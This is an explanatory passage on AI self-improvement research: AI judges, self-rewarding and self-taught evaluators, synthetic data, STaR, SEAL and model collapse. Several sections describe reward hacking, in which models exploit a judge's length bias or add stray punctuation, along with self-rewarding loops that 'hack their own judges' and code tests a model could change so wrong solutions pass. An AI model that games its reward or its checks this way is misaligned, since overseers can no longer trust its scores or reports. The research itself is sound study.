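AI judges can choose an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as the order in which they read the answers. Lee and colleagues counted how often a judge chose the same position after they swapped two summaries. The largest PaLM 2 did so in 18% of pairs and the smallest in 56%, more than the 50% expected by chance. When this happened, the large judge nearly always chose the first summary and the small one nearly always chose the second. Averaging over both orders removes most of this error, but it requires running the judge twice as often and provides little information about the pairs where the judge goes by position.

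Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer is sometimes better. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes a bias towards longer answers even when they are less clear or less accurate. It also describes self-enhancement bias, where a judge favours its own answers. This is a problem when a model compares its answers with another model's. When all the answers come from one model, the bias can't favour one model over another, but it might still favour the answers most typical of the model's own style.

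Errors that hardly matter in a single comparison can matter a great deal in training. A judge that adds a tenth of a point for every extra paragraph will still rank a good answer above a bad one. But once the model in training always writes good answers, adding paragraphs may be the easiest way left to raise its score, and training will push it to add them. This is called reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking, and it is the same Goodhart problem that made over-trained constitutional assistants scold people.

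In Lee and colleagues' experiments, models trained with either kind of label began ending their summaries with stray full stops and spaces, possibly for this reason. The researchers removed these with a program before people rated the summaries. They also describe how a reward model goes stale. It learns from the starting model's answers, so its scores become less reliable as training changes how the model answers. Having the judge score each new answer directly avoids this problem, but any bias in the judge remains.

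The KL penalty limits over-optimisation by keeping the model near its starting point. It can't correct the judge's errors, so a stronger penalty also holds back real improvement.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

A fixed judge limits how far this kind of training can go. In January 2024, Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University proposed using one model as both writer and judge, so that the judge can improve along with the writer (*Self-Rewarding Language Models*).

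The researchers began with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of judging, chosen to agree with human rankings. Each later round then had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new requests.
2. The current model writes four answers to each request.
3. The current model scores each answer out of five, three times, and the program averages the scores.
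4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, and the researchers train the current model on these pairs to get the next one.

For the last step, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on the pairs and so does not need a separate reward model.

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
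| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Score on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The first model had learned only from the initial examples, so the table covers two rounds of self-rewarding. The win rate rose by about five points in each round. Some of that gain may come from longer answers, since the third model's were on average 2.3 times as long as the first's. The researchers acknowledge this. They also compared answers to 50 requests in a small blind test, and the later models did better there too.

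The experiment is interesting for RSI because the model got better at judging as it got better at following instructions, even though nobody gave it new examples of judging after the start. Yuan and colleagues call this "a kind of virtuous circle". But the improvement was small. The initial judging examples had raised agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-rewarding added just three more points. The wording of the judge's instructions mattered far more. Before the model had seen any examples of judging, one scoring prompt gave 65.1% agreement and another gave 26.6%.

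The training loop also relied partly on other models. A fixed model wrote the requests, and another company's model, Claude 2, compared saved versions during training to help decide when to stop. The method helped mostly with writing and general knowledge, and much less with mathematics and reasoning. The researchers concluded that it mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows, and they expected the effect to level off in realistic settings.

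### Why the gains stall

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up by researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, attributes the limits of self-rewarding training to the model's judging. Self-rewarding trains a model to write better answers, and any improvement in its judging is a side effect. If the judging doesn't keep up, further training either stops helping or teaches the model to exploit its own judging mistakes.

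The follow-up adds a third role, the meta-judge. The model writes answers, scores each one up to 11 times, and then compares pairs of its own judgments to decide which is more accurate. The researchers train it on the preferred judgments as well as the preferred answers. To control length, they pick the shortest answer among those with nearly the top score as the winner, and the longest among those with nearly the bottom score as the loser. The meta-judge also preferred long judgments, so they had to filter those too.

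Training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and ran for four rounds, once with the meta-judge and once without it. Both versions used the correction for length. The table shows their length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Round | Self-rewarding | With the meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
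| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Ordinary self-rewarding nearly stalled in the fourth round, while the version with the meta-judge gained another four points. This supports the explanation only in part. The researchers trained the model's judging only in the first two rounds, so continued direct training of the judge can't explain the fourth-round gain. The meta-judge also has the same problem, because nothing in the method trains it.

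Breaking the problem into smaller pieces may help too. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the model judged individual steps of mathematical solutions, and it got better at both mathematics and judging over the rounds. This suggests that Yuan and colleagues' weak results in mathematics were partly due to how they set up the judging.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies an even simpler loop, in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives to an answer. If a model gives one answer a probability of 40% and another 10%, the rewards are −0.9 and −2.3, so training favours the first. This loop is self-contained. It makes the model more consistent, which helps if its most likely answers tend to be right but otherwise makes it more confident in its mistakes. Even so, the paper cites experiments on reasoning tasks where this reward did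 better than trained reward models.

Chen and colleagues found in their survey that self-rewarding loops tend to "hack their own judges". In these experiments, the quality of the judge is a large part of why gains from self-training shrink.

### Meta's Self-Taught Evaluator

If the judge is the weak point, researchers can try to improve it separately, but it is hard to find examples where the right verdict is known without asking people. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) created such examples by deliberately making one answer worse.

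The researchers took 20,582 requests that people had typed into chatbots. For each one, a model called Mixtral wrote an ordinary answer, then wrote a slightly different request and a good answer to that. The second answer was usually a bad answer to the original request, so the researchers could label the first as better without anybody comparing the two. Asking the model directly for a bad answer worked less well.

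In the first round, Mixtral then wrote an explanation and a verdict for each pair 15 times. The program kept one explanation that reached the right verdict and discarded the pair if there was none. The researchers fine-tuned the judge, which started as Llama-3-70B-Instruct, on the kept explanations. They then repeated the process with the improved judge writing the explanations.

Over five rounds, the judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of judging, rose from 75.4% to 83.9%, 86.0%, 87.5%, 87.7% and 88.3%. The first round added 8.5 points, and the last two together added less than one. A judge trained once on about 10,000 human-labelled examples scored 85.6%, so the synthetic labels did at least as well. But on a second test, which measures how often the judge agrees with people's verdicts on conversations, it scored 77.8% at the start and 78.9% after five rounds, with no steady rise after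 the first, so the later gains on RewardBench may not carry over to judging in general.

The improved judge helps with the next round by writing the explanations used as training data. But each round of fine-tuning starts again from the original Llama model, so the improvement carries over only through that data. The result is a better judge. Wang and colleagues didn't use it to train a better chatbot, though they say developers could.

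GZERO Media, a news outlet, described the work as an attempt to build a model that can "evaluate and improve itself without reliance on humans". It said this could lead to AI that senses its own imperfections and improves without being told to, and that this was "maybe" dystopian.

This description is partly fair, since the paper itself calls the method "self-improvement" and stresses that its training loop uses no human preference labels. But "without reliance on humans" overstates the method's independence. People wrote the requests and devised the trick that makes the labels reliable, and Wang and colleagues say the starting model must already be reasonably well aligned with human preferences. The judge also doesn't detect its own errors. The program discards wrong verdicts by checking them against labels that were fixed before the judge received the answers.

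### DeepSeek and Tsinghua's self-principled critique tuning

In April 2025, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University published another way to train a judge, called self-principled critique tuning (Liu, Wang and colleagues, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*). The method is meant for requests that have no answer key.

The judge reads a request and one or more answers. It writes a few principles suited to that request, then a critique of the answers based on those principles, and finally a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. "Self-principled" means the judge writes the principles, whereas people wrote them in Constitutional AI.

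The researchers trained the judge in two stages. First, they collected sample judgments from an earlier DeepSeek model, kept those that picked the right answer, and fine-tuned the new judge on them. They built the main version on Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google. In the second stage, they trained the judge on about 237,000 examples with known verdicts. It received a reward of +1 if it gave the highest score to the answer labelled best, and −1 otherwise. When an example had only one answer, the judge had to give the correct score to receive +1.

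Those labels are essential, and they came from existing sets of preferences and from questions with checkable answers. In a preliminary test on difficult chat examples, GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time without any principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. It reached 77.8% only when the researchers filtered the principles, keeping those that led to correct verdicts. The gain came from the filter, which added information about which principles worked.

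The finished judge also gets better when it judges the same answers several times and adds up the scores. Its average over four sets of tests was 67.9% with one sample, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. When a second trained model selected the more reliable half of the judgments, the average rose to 72.8%, slightly above GPT-4o's 71.3%.

This extra effort helps less with questions of fact. On pairs where only correctness matters, the judge was right 59.8% of the time in a single pass, compared with 66.7% for a simpler reward model that just outputs a score. Given a reference answer, the judge's accuracy rose to 91.6%, so it was much better at comparing an answer with a correct one than at working out for itself which answer was right.

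Liu and colleagues tested the judge on examples with known verdicts and list using it to train other models as future work, so the experiment didn't create a feedback loop. Over-optimisation also affected the judge's own training. When the KL penalty was too small, the judge's performance tended to collapse on some parts of the tests.

### How the press covered the DeepSeek paper

Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek and Tsinghua Developing Self-Improving AI Models* (2025), published on 7 April, opens by describing an effort to reduce the training that DeepSeek's models need, and so lower operating costs, by rewarding more accurate and understandable answers. This is more modest than the headline suggests. A longer article with the same opening, The Edge Malaysia's *DeepSeek teams up with Tsinghua University to develop self-improving AI models* (2025), describes the method by name and its test results,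 but never explains in what sense the models improve themselves.

Davies went further in the Euronews article *China's DeepSeek finds a way to help AI get better*, attributing to the researchers the claim that DeepSeek "had developed a technique for self-improving AI models". The article describes a built-in judge that checks the AI's planned response whenever a user asks a question and gives positive feedback that helps the AI improve. A reader would reasonably conclude that the chatbot learns from each conversation.

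Liu and colleagues claim that a judge can become more accurate by doing more computation each time it is used, and that this can work better than making the judge larger. The weights of the judge and of the model whose answers it scores stay fixed during this process. The researchers don't describe their models as self-improving in the paper's abstract or main text, and they write that their approach "does not aim to diminish human oversight".

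The point about cost is also only partly right. With 32 judgments per example, the 27-billion-weight judge scored 88.5% on RewardBench, about the same as a version with 671 billion weights. That could save money on training, though the comparison was uneven because the larger version had skipped the second training stage. But the researchers say that a judge that writes critiques is much less efficient than one that only outputs a score, which limits its use in large-scale training.

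The headlines may owe something to the "self" in the method's name, which refers only to who writes the principles.

### The five questions

| Question | Google's RLAIF | Self-rewarding | Self-Taught Evaluator | Self-principled critique tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | The weights of the model that writes answers | The weights of one model that writes and judges | The weights of a judge | The weights of a judge |
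| Who or what decides that the result is better? | A fixed AI judge in training, human raters afterwards | The current model in training; Claude 2, GPT-4 and the researchers in testing | Labels known from how the pairs were made, then standard tests | Existing labels, then standard tests |
| Does the improved system carry out the next round? | No | Yes, for answers and scores | In part: it writes explanations for the next judge | No |
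| Do the gains shrink? | Not tested over several rounds | Slightly for judging in two rounds; almost to nothing by round four in the follow-up | Yes, sharply after the first round | Not tested over several rounds, though extra judgments help less and less |
| Which choices do people still make? | The tasks, the prompts and both models | The first examples, the scoring rules and the training recipe | The requests, the way to make bad answers and the starting model | The labelled data, the reward rule and the base model |

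Self-rewarding training comes closest to recursion, because the improved model both writes and scores the training material for its successor. The successor gets better at answering requests and, to a smaller extent, at judging answers. As with Constitutional AI, nobody tested whether the model also got better at devising training methods. When self-rewarding models began writing increasingly long answers and their gains were at risk of leveling off, researchers, not the model, diagnosed the problem and added the length correction and the meta-judge.

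## Training on text that models wrote

Developers train models on an AI judge's verdicts and also on synthetic data, which here means whole documents, conversations and solutions that a model wrote. News that a company uses synthetic data can suggest that its AI is teaching itself. It can also suggest that the AI will get worse, as models did in some well-known experiments when they learned from earlier models' output. Either impression can mislead, because the term covers several quite different practices.

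### Three kinds of synthetic data

In distillation, a stronger model writes text to train a weaker one, which mostly spreads abilities that already exist. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the company's models with 8 and 70 billion weights got much better at coding when they were trained on a larger model's output. In *Synthetic data*, a 2023 post in the newsletter Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert advised developers to always use the best model available to write training data. He also expected text from GPT-4 to help train its successor, GPT-5, because it would add more useful variety than bias, and because the alternative was often the average Reddit comment.

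Developers can also train a model on its own answers after throwing out the bad ones. This is called self-training. Any new information comes from whatever sorts the good answers from the bad.

Finally, a model can rewrite text that people wrote. To teach Llama 3 to explain code, Meta had it write documentation for existing programs, then write the programs again from the documentation alone. Llama 3 scored each result against the original program, and Meta kept the examples with the best scores. Most of the content comes from people, and the model puts it into a form more useful for training.

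Only self-training looks much like an AI improving itself, and even there the filter does much of the work.

### STaR: sample, check, keep, retrain

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted a model to reason step by step before answering, but had few examples of written-out reasoning to train it on. They did have large sets of questions with known answers. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Each round had four steps:

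1. Sample: the model reads ten worked examples, then writes its reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. Check: a program compares each answer with the answer key.
3. Keep: the program saves the reasoning that led to correct answers and discards the rest.
4. Retrain: the researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on the saved reasoning, and the resulting model writes the answers for the next round.

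The model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong, so the process stalls once the model stops solving new ones. The researchers gave the model the correct answer to each failed question as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there. The program then removed the hint from the training data, as if the model had found the answer unaided. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct.

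GPT-J answered 36.6% of the questions correctly when given only the worked examples. STaR raised this to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. Fine-tuning GPT-J on the answers alone gave 60.0%, and a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, about 30 times as large, scored 73.0%.

The check covers only the final answer. With five options, a model that guesses will be right about one time in five, and the faulty reasoning behind those correct guesses goes into the training set. The model also has to be fairly capable at the start. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not start improving this way even on arithmetic.

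Zelikman and colleagues write that STaR "lets a model improve itself by learning from its own generated reasoning". The model did write the reasoning, but separating the good reasoning from the bad required thousands of answers that the model did not supply.

### ReST-EM: the same loop on harder problems

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied a similar method, called ReST-EM, to Google's PaLM 2 models. They used 7,500 competition mathematics problems from a set called MATH and 2,342 programming problems from one called APPS. The model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem. A program checked them against known answers or test cases and kept at most ten per problem, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate. Fine-tuning then maximised

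J(θ) = E[r(x, y) log p(y|x)]

where θ stands for the model's weights, p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to solution y for problem x, and r is 1 if the solution passed the check and 0 if it failed. Failed solutions are multiplied by zero and drop out, so training makes the model more likely to write solutions like those that passed.

In mathematics, the largest model scored 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped a little. In programming, nearly all the gain came in the first round, and the second made the model worse. Scores on the training problems kept rising, which suggests the model was overfitting to a small set of problems.

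Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on solutions to about 5,000 mathematics problems, using either one human-written solution to each problem or one of the model's own. The model learned more from its own solutions, perhaps because they were closer to how it already wrote. This is an advantage of self-training, though a smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the large model's solutions than from its own.

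The researchers say that for any new task, the method still needs a set of problems, which people would have to collect, and a way to score the solutions. They suggest that future work should automate these manual parts, probably with language models.

### What Meta found with its largest model

Llama 3 405B was the largest model in its family, so Meta could have distilled it only from another company's model. Meta first tried training it on coding data that the model itself had generated. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that this was "not helpful (and can even degrade performance)" but gives no figures.

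Meta then added what it calls execution feedback. The model wrote programming problems inspired by random snippets of real code, along with a solution to each. Automatic tools checked each solution for syntax and style errors, and a separate program ran tests that the model had also written. If anything failed, the model received the error message and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. Meta collected about a million conversations this way and repeated the process over several rounds, using each improved model to write better data for the next.

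The check was only partly independent of the model. When a test failed, the model could fix the code or change the test, so a wrong solution could pass if the model wrote a test containing the same mistake. Meta acknowledges that the check did not ensure complete correctness. But running the code exposed crashes regardless of how the model judged it, and this outside information was apparently enough to make self-training worthwhile.

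Meta's report is unusually detailed. *Synthetic Data Distorts Models*, a 2024 article from DeepLearning.AI, lists Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3 among the leading models trained on synthetic data. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more recent model, mentions synthetic data only briefly. The term could cover distillation, rewriting or both there, and the card leaves out how much of the text was synthetic and how Anthropic checked it. Anthropic has published far more about particular datasets, such as the advice that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for its own training.

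### SEAL: a model that writes its own study notes

In SEAL, the model's own output also helps determine how its weights will change. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compare the model to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. They call each set of notes a "self-edit".

In the main experiment, the model (Qwen2.5-7B) reads a short factual passage and lists several things that follow from it. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on this list, then ask the copy questions about the passage without showing it the passage. This inner loop puts facts into the weights.

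The outer loop trains the model to write better notes. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five sets of notes, and the researchers test a separate copy of the model on each set. They then fine-tune the model on the notes that helped most, using the ReST-EM method. They run this process twice. The table shows how many questions the model answered correctly after learning from one passage at a time and after learning from 200 together.

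| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

A model with 7 billion weights thus learned to write notes at least as useful to it as those of GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. But the outer loop accounts for only part of the gain. With 200 passages, the notes the model wrote before this training raised its score by 8.8 points over the passages alone, and learning to write better notes added another 2.8. Further rounds brought diminishing returns.

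The other experiment used visual puzzles from a test called ARC and a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. Here a self-edit was a choice of settings, such as whether to rotate or flip the example puzzles and how fast to train. The researchers wrote the tools that carried out these choices. The success rate rose from 20% before the outer loop to 72.5% after it. The evaluation covered only eight puzzles with five attempts at each, so 72.5% is 29 successes out of 40. The researchers had also picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings, and with the best settings people devised, it solved all of them.

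When the researchers used SEAL to update a model's weights on one passage after another, the model also got gradually worse at questions about the earlier passages. The method is slow, because testing one set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds. It also requires questions and correct answers for every passage used in training.

Only the outer loop has a recursive element, since the model that has learned to write better notes writes the next batch. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, points out that each self-edit in the inner loop moves a passage's information into the weights but is not meant to make the model better at absorbing the next passage. Memorising a passage about medieval churches, for example, does not make a model better at writing notes.

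### "Becoming reality": how VentureBeat covered SEAL

The technology news site VentureBeat reported on an updated version of the paper in late 2025, under a headline that self-improving language models are "becoming reality". This is true in a narrow sense, and the researchers had used similar language. They describe SEAL as enabling language models "to improve themselves" and imagine later models that keep improving on rare topics without extra supervision.

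The article's opening claims more than the experiments support. It contrasts SEAL with models that depend on fixed outside data and "human-crafted optimization pipelines", but SEAL depends on both, since people supplied the passages, the questions, the instruction to list implications and the tools for the puzzles. The article reports that accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0% after two rounds of reinforcement learning, but omits that the model had already reached 39.7% with its own notes before any reinforcement learning.

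Further down, VentureBeat covers SEAL's limits quite well, including the forgetting, the computation required and the need for reference answers. It quotes Pari as saying that SEAL is "an initial work" that "requires much more testing". It also quotes posts on X, including one by a marketer who wrote that MIT had "built an AI that can rewrite its own code to get smarter". SEAL writes training text and chooses settings, but it doesn't rewrite any code, including the program the researchers wrote to run both loops.

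### The model collapse experiment

The opposite misreading is that training a model on model output must make it worse, so recursive self-improvement is impossible. This claim usually rests on *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), which studied what would happen to future models as AI-written text filled the web.

The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small open model from Meta with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. They measured the result by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write a continuation of each. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to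 train the next model. That model wrote the data for the one after it, and so on.

The researchers ran the experiment in two ways. In the first, later generations trained on none of the original articles, and performance fell. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to text about something translated into more than 100 languages. In the second, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and there was "only minor degradation".

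The damage begins with rare things. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a certain bird, and a model that has learned this perfectly writes a thousand texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the bird. If so, neither the next model nor any later one can learn about it. Common things can disappear the same way, but it takes longer. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each generation learns only from a fixed number of samples from the previous one, a simple model of this kind eventually produces the same output every time.

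That proof doesn't say how soon this happens. For the same simple case, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give the average loss per generation:

E[V′] = (1 − 1/N) V

Here V is a measure of diversity before the new generation, V′ is the same measure afterwards, and N is the number of samples. With ten samples, a generation loses a tenth of its diversity on average. With a thousand, it loses a thousandth, and diversity takes about 690 generations to halve. Real models have other sources of error and can get worse much faster, but the calculation shows how much the loss of diversity depends on conditions such as sample size.

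### What happens when the real data stay

In their more damaging experiment, Shumailov and colleagues discarded all the original text after the first generation, which developers have little reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested both replacing the old data in each generation and adding the new data to it. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, from scratch on simple children's stories. The models got worse with each generation when synthetic stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed as good or got slightly better when synthetic stories were added to them.

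GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment. The original text can evidently come from models and still keep later models stable, as long as it is good and developers keep it in the training data.

The researchers also explained why this happens in a much simpler setting, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to data. Call the error from the first fit 1. If each generation replaces the data, every fit adds the same amount of error, so the total after 100 generations is 100. If each generation replaces the data with a larger synthetic set, generation *i* adds 1/*i*, so the total after 100 generations is about 5.2, but it grows without limit. If the data accumulate, generation *i* adds at most 1/*i*², so the total never exceeds about 1.6.

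Keeping earlier data in the training set does not always prevent collapse. In a test with images of faces, it slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the models lost details such as glasses. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly, although the examples that prove this are artificial.

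### From model collapse to a limit on self-improvement

Zenil and colleagues ask whether self-training could lead to an intelligence explosion. Their argument starts from what happens when training goes perfectly. Suppose a successor R learns only to imitate the output of a model Q. Its average loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The first term depends only on Q, so training can't change it. The second measures how much R differs from Q and is zero only when the two are identical. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. Sampling errors can make a successor differ from Q, but nothing in the training makes those differences improvements.

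This is a strong argument against one kind of loop, in which models only imitate models. It does not cover STaR, where an answer key determines what the next model imitates. Zenil and colleagues accept this and say their thesis is narrower than "a universal impossibility theorem". In their view, a self-improving system needs some check that can prove it wrong, but people don't have to provide it. The check can be an experiment, a proof checker or a measurement.

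They also show that training can avoid collapse even if outside data don't kea minimum share of each round's training data. In their simplest model, each round mixes some outside data with the model's own output. If the outside share is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on, it falls to 1% by the 99th round, but by then only 1% of the original error is left. If the share falls much faster (1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on), about half of the original error remains forever. So anyone who argues that outside information dwindles to nothing must also show how fast it dwindles.

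The paper's subtitle, which is blunter than its thesis, is that self-improvement and the singularity "are not near without symbolic model synthesis". Zenil and colleagues use "symbolic model synthesis" to mean building and testing explicit structures, such as programs or equations. They include any neural network that does this, and they describe current Fable and Astra models as already incorporating it. Under that definition, the limit applies to a purely imitative model but not obviously to the systems that leading companies now build.

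### The photocopier argument

Matt Heusser, a software testing consultant, gives the popular version of the argument in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). He compares AI that trains AI to a photocopy of a photocopy, which gets worse each time. He fairly complains that companies call ordinary model training "recursive self-improvement" while knowing that people will hear something grander. He then asks how a model could tell whether its output is correct without people in the loop. He concedes that an AI could test its work with outside software or its own checks, but says "then we have the photocopy problem" and cites the *Nature* paper as proof.

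The *Nature* experiments can't support that step because they included no check on the quality of the text. Meta ran Llama 3's coding data through tools that could reject a bad program, and it reports that self-training became useful only after it added them. Heusser has a point about checks that a model writes for itself, which are a weaker safeguard, but weak checks are a different problem from model collapse.

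Researchers make similar claims. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats collapse as a separate barrier to recursive self-improvement that would affect even a model with perfect knowledge of itself. It describes collapse as highly sensitive to "even minimal synthetic fractions". The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) is more measured and lists collapse among several problems, including cost and weak oversight.

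Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. *Position* (2025), a critique of this research, counts at least eight definitions. Under one, a model has collapsed if extra data helps it less than the same amount of real data would. By that definition, even a little synthetic text might cause collapse while the model keeps improving. Readers who take collapse to mean that a model's output degrades into gibberish are using a different definition.

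### Why the studies seem to contradict each other

*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) compared studies that found self-improvement with studies that found collapse. Those that found improvement tended to use capable models with carefully designed prompts and filters, and to test the results on useful tasks. Those that found collapse mostly used tiny models and unguided text, and measured how well the models still predicted their original training data. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

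To separate them, the researchers used capable open models, OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion weights, but kept the data generation simple. In each round, the model wrote a billion tokens of text, starting from nothing or from the first few words of a real document, and then trained on that text. After three rounds, the smaller model's average score on six standard tests fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the larger model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. So even with better models and more practical tests, this training lowered performance.

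The researchers also tried filtering the smaller model's text by how predictable it was to that same model. After one round, the best filtered version only matched the starting score. The filter may have helped so much less than STaR's answer key because its information came from the model being trained.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the gains from successful self-training probably come from "human-designed" methods that bring in outside intelligence, not from the model refining itself. STaR, ReST-EM and Llama 3 fit that conclusion, but the experiment tested only the simple method, so it can't show which part of a more elaborate method makes the difference, or that people must be the designers. The decline was also small, about one or two points over three rounds. For the larger model, another billion tokens of the kinds of text it was originally trained on didn't raise the average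 either, so part of the failure to improve may be largely unrelated to who wrote the text.

### The five questions

| Question | STaR and ReST-EM | Llama 3's coding data | SEAL | Unfiltered self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | The model's weights, so that it solves more problems of the same kind | The weights of the largest Llama 3 model | The weights: the inner loop adds facts, the outer loop improves the notes | The model's weights, usually for the worse |
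| Who or what decides that the result is better? | Answer keys and test cases | Automatic code checks, and tests that the model wrote | Reference questions and answers | Nothing during training |
| Does the improved system carry out the next round? | Yes, it writes the next solutions | Yes, it writes the next data | Yes, it writes the next notes | Yes, it writes the next training text |
| Do the gains shrink? | Yes, often after one or two rounds | Not reported | Yes, after two rounds | There are none to shrink |
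| Which choices do people still make? | The problems, the answer keys and the training recipe | The recipe, the checking tools and the number of rounds | The passages, the questions and the tools | The amount of text and whether to keep the real data |

In all four cases, the latest model writes material for the next round, so all are recursive in that limited sense. Models got worse only in the case with no outside check. In the other three, people supplied nearly all the checks. The exception was the tests that Llama 3 wrote for its own code, which are also the most likely to share the model's mistakes.

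## Why self-training gains level off, and when they last longer

Self-training tends to produce smaller gains with each round, even when the improved model does part of the work in the next one. Several research groups attribute this to the difference between producing a good answer and recognising one.

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 is right. Suppose a model multiplies reliably and finds the right pair in two of every ten attempts. It can make ten attempts at each of a thousand such problems, multiply each pair and discard the wrong ones. If developers train it on the remaining pairs, it will find the right pair more often, although nobody gave it any answers.

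Self-training helps only while the model is better at checking answers than at producing them. Once nearly all its first attempts pass its own check, it discards few of them, and training on the rest teaches it almost nothing. If the check has a consistent error, such as a mistake in multiplying, the model will accept some wrong answers, and further rounds will make it more likely to produce them. Further gains require something new, such as a better check, harder problems or outside information.

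### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this difference into a quantity that researchers can measure:

gap = J(answers the model accepts) − J(all its answers)

Suppose a model writes 100 answers and gets 40 right. It then accepts 50 of those answers, of which 30 are right. Accuracy is 40% before filtering and 60% after, so the gap is 20 points. If training copies the accepted answers perfectly, the next model will be right 60% of the time. Any error in copying reduces the gain.

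The account holds only if the model's answers vary in quality, its checks give some information about which answers are better, and training reproduces the accepted answers fairly faithfully. The second condition fails surprisingly often. In tests on mathematics problems, very small models got some answers right but could not pick them out, so their checks were no use for choosing which answers to train on.

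The gap also depends heavily on the task, as these results for three sizes of the Qwen-2 model show.

| | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions: accuracy | 13.9% | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Factual questions: gap | 0.04 points | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |
| Small sudoku puzzles: accuracy | 0.6% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| Small sudoku puzzles: gap | 0.04 points | −0.1 points | 17.0 points |

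Checking adds almost nothing on factual questions, because a model that never learned a fact is unlikely to recognise it. Sudoku is a standard example of a puzzle that is easier to check than to solve, but only the largest model benefited. Filtering raised its accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. Checking a grid still takes some reasoning, which the smaller models apparently couldn't do.

Song and colleagues then repeated the loop on grade-school mathematics with models of 7 to 72 billion weights. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. Part of the first-round gain in the two smaller models came from learning to put answers in the format the test required, rather than from better mathematics.

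The models' answers also became less varied. After training, a model was more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many. Song and colleagues suspect that the models misjudged some rare correct answers and so learned not to write them. But loss of variety may not explain every decline, because Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent relationship between text variety and test scores in their unfiltered self-training.

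Better checking can widen the gap. With the largest Qwen-2 model, three ways of asking for a verdict each gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and accepting only answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points. Using a stronger model as the checker also helped, but the loop then used another model's knowledge.

### Sharpening

The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, implies that a model can't create new information by training on its own output. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) argues that such training can still help because a model can hold knowledge that it rarely manages to use.

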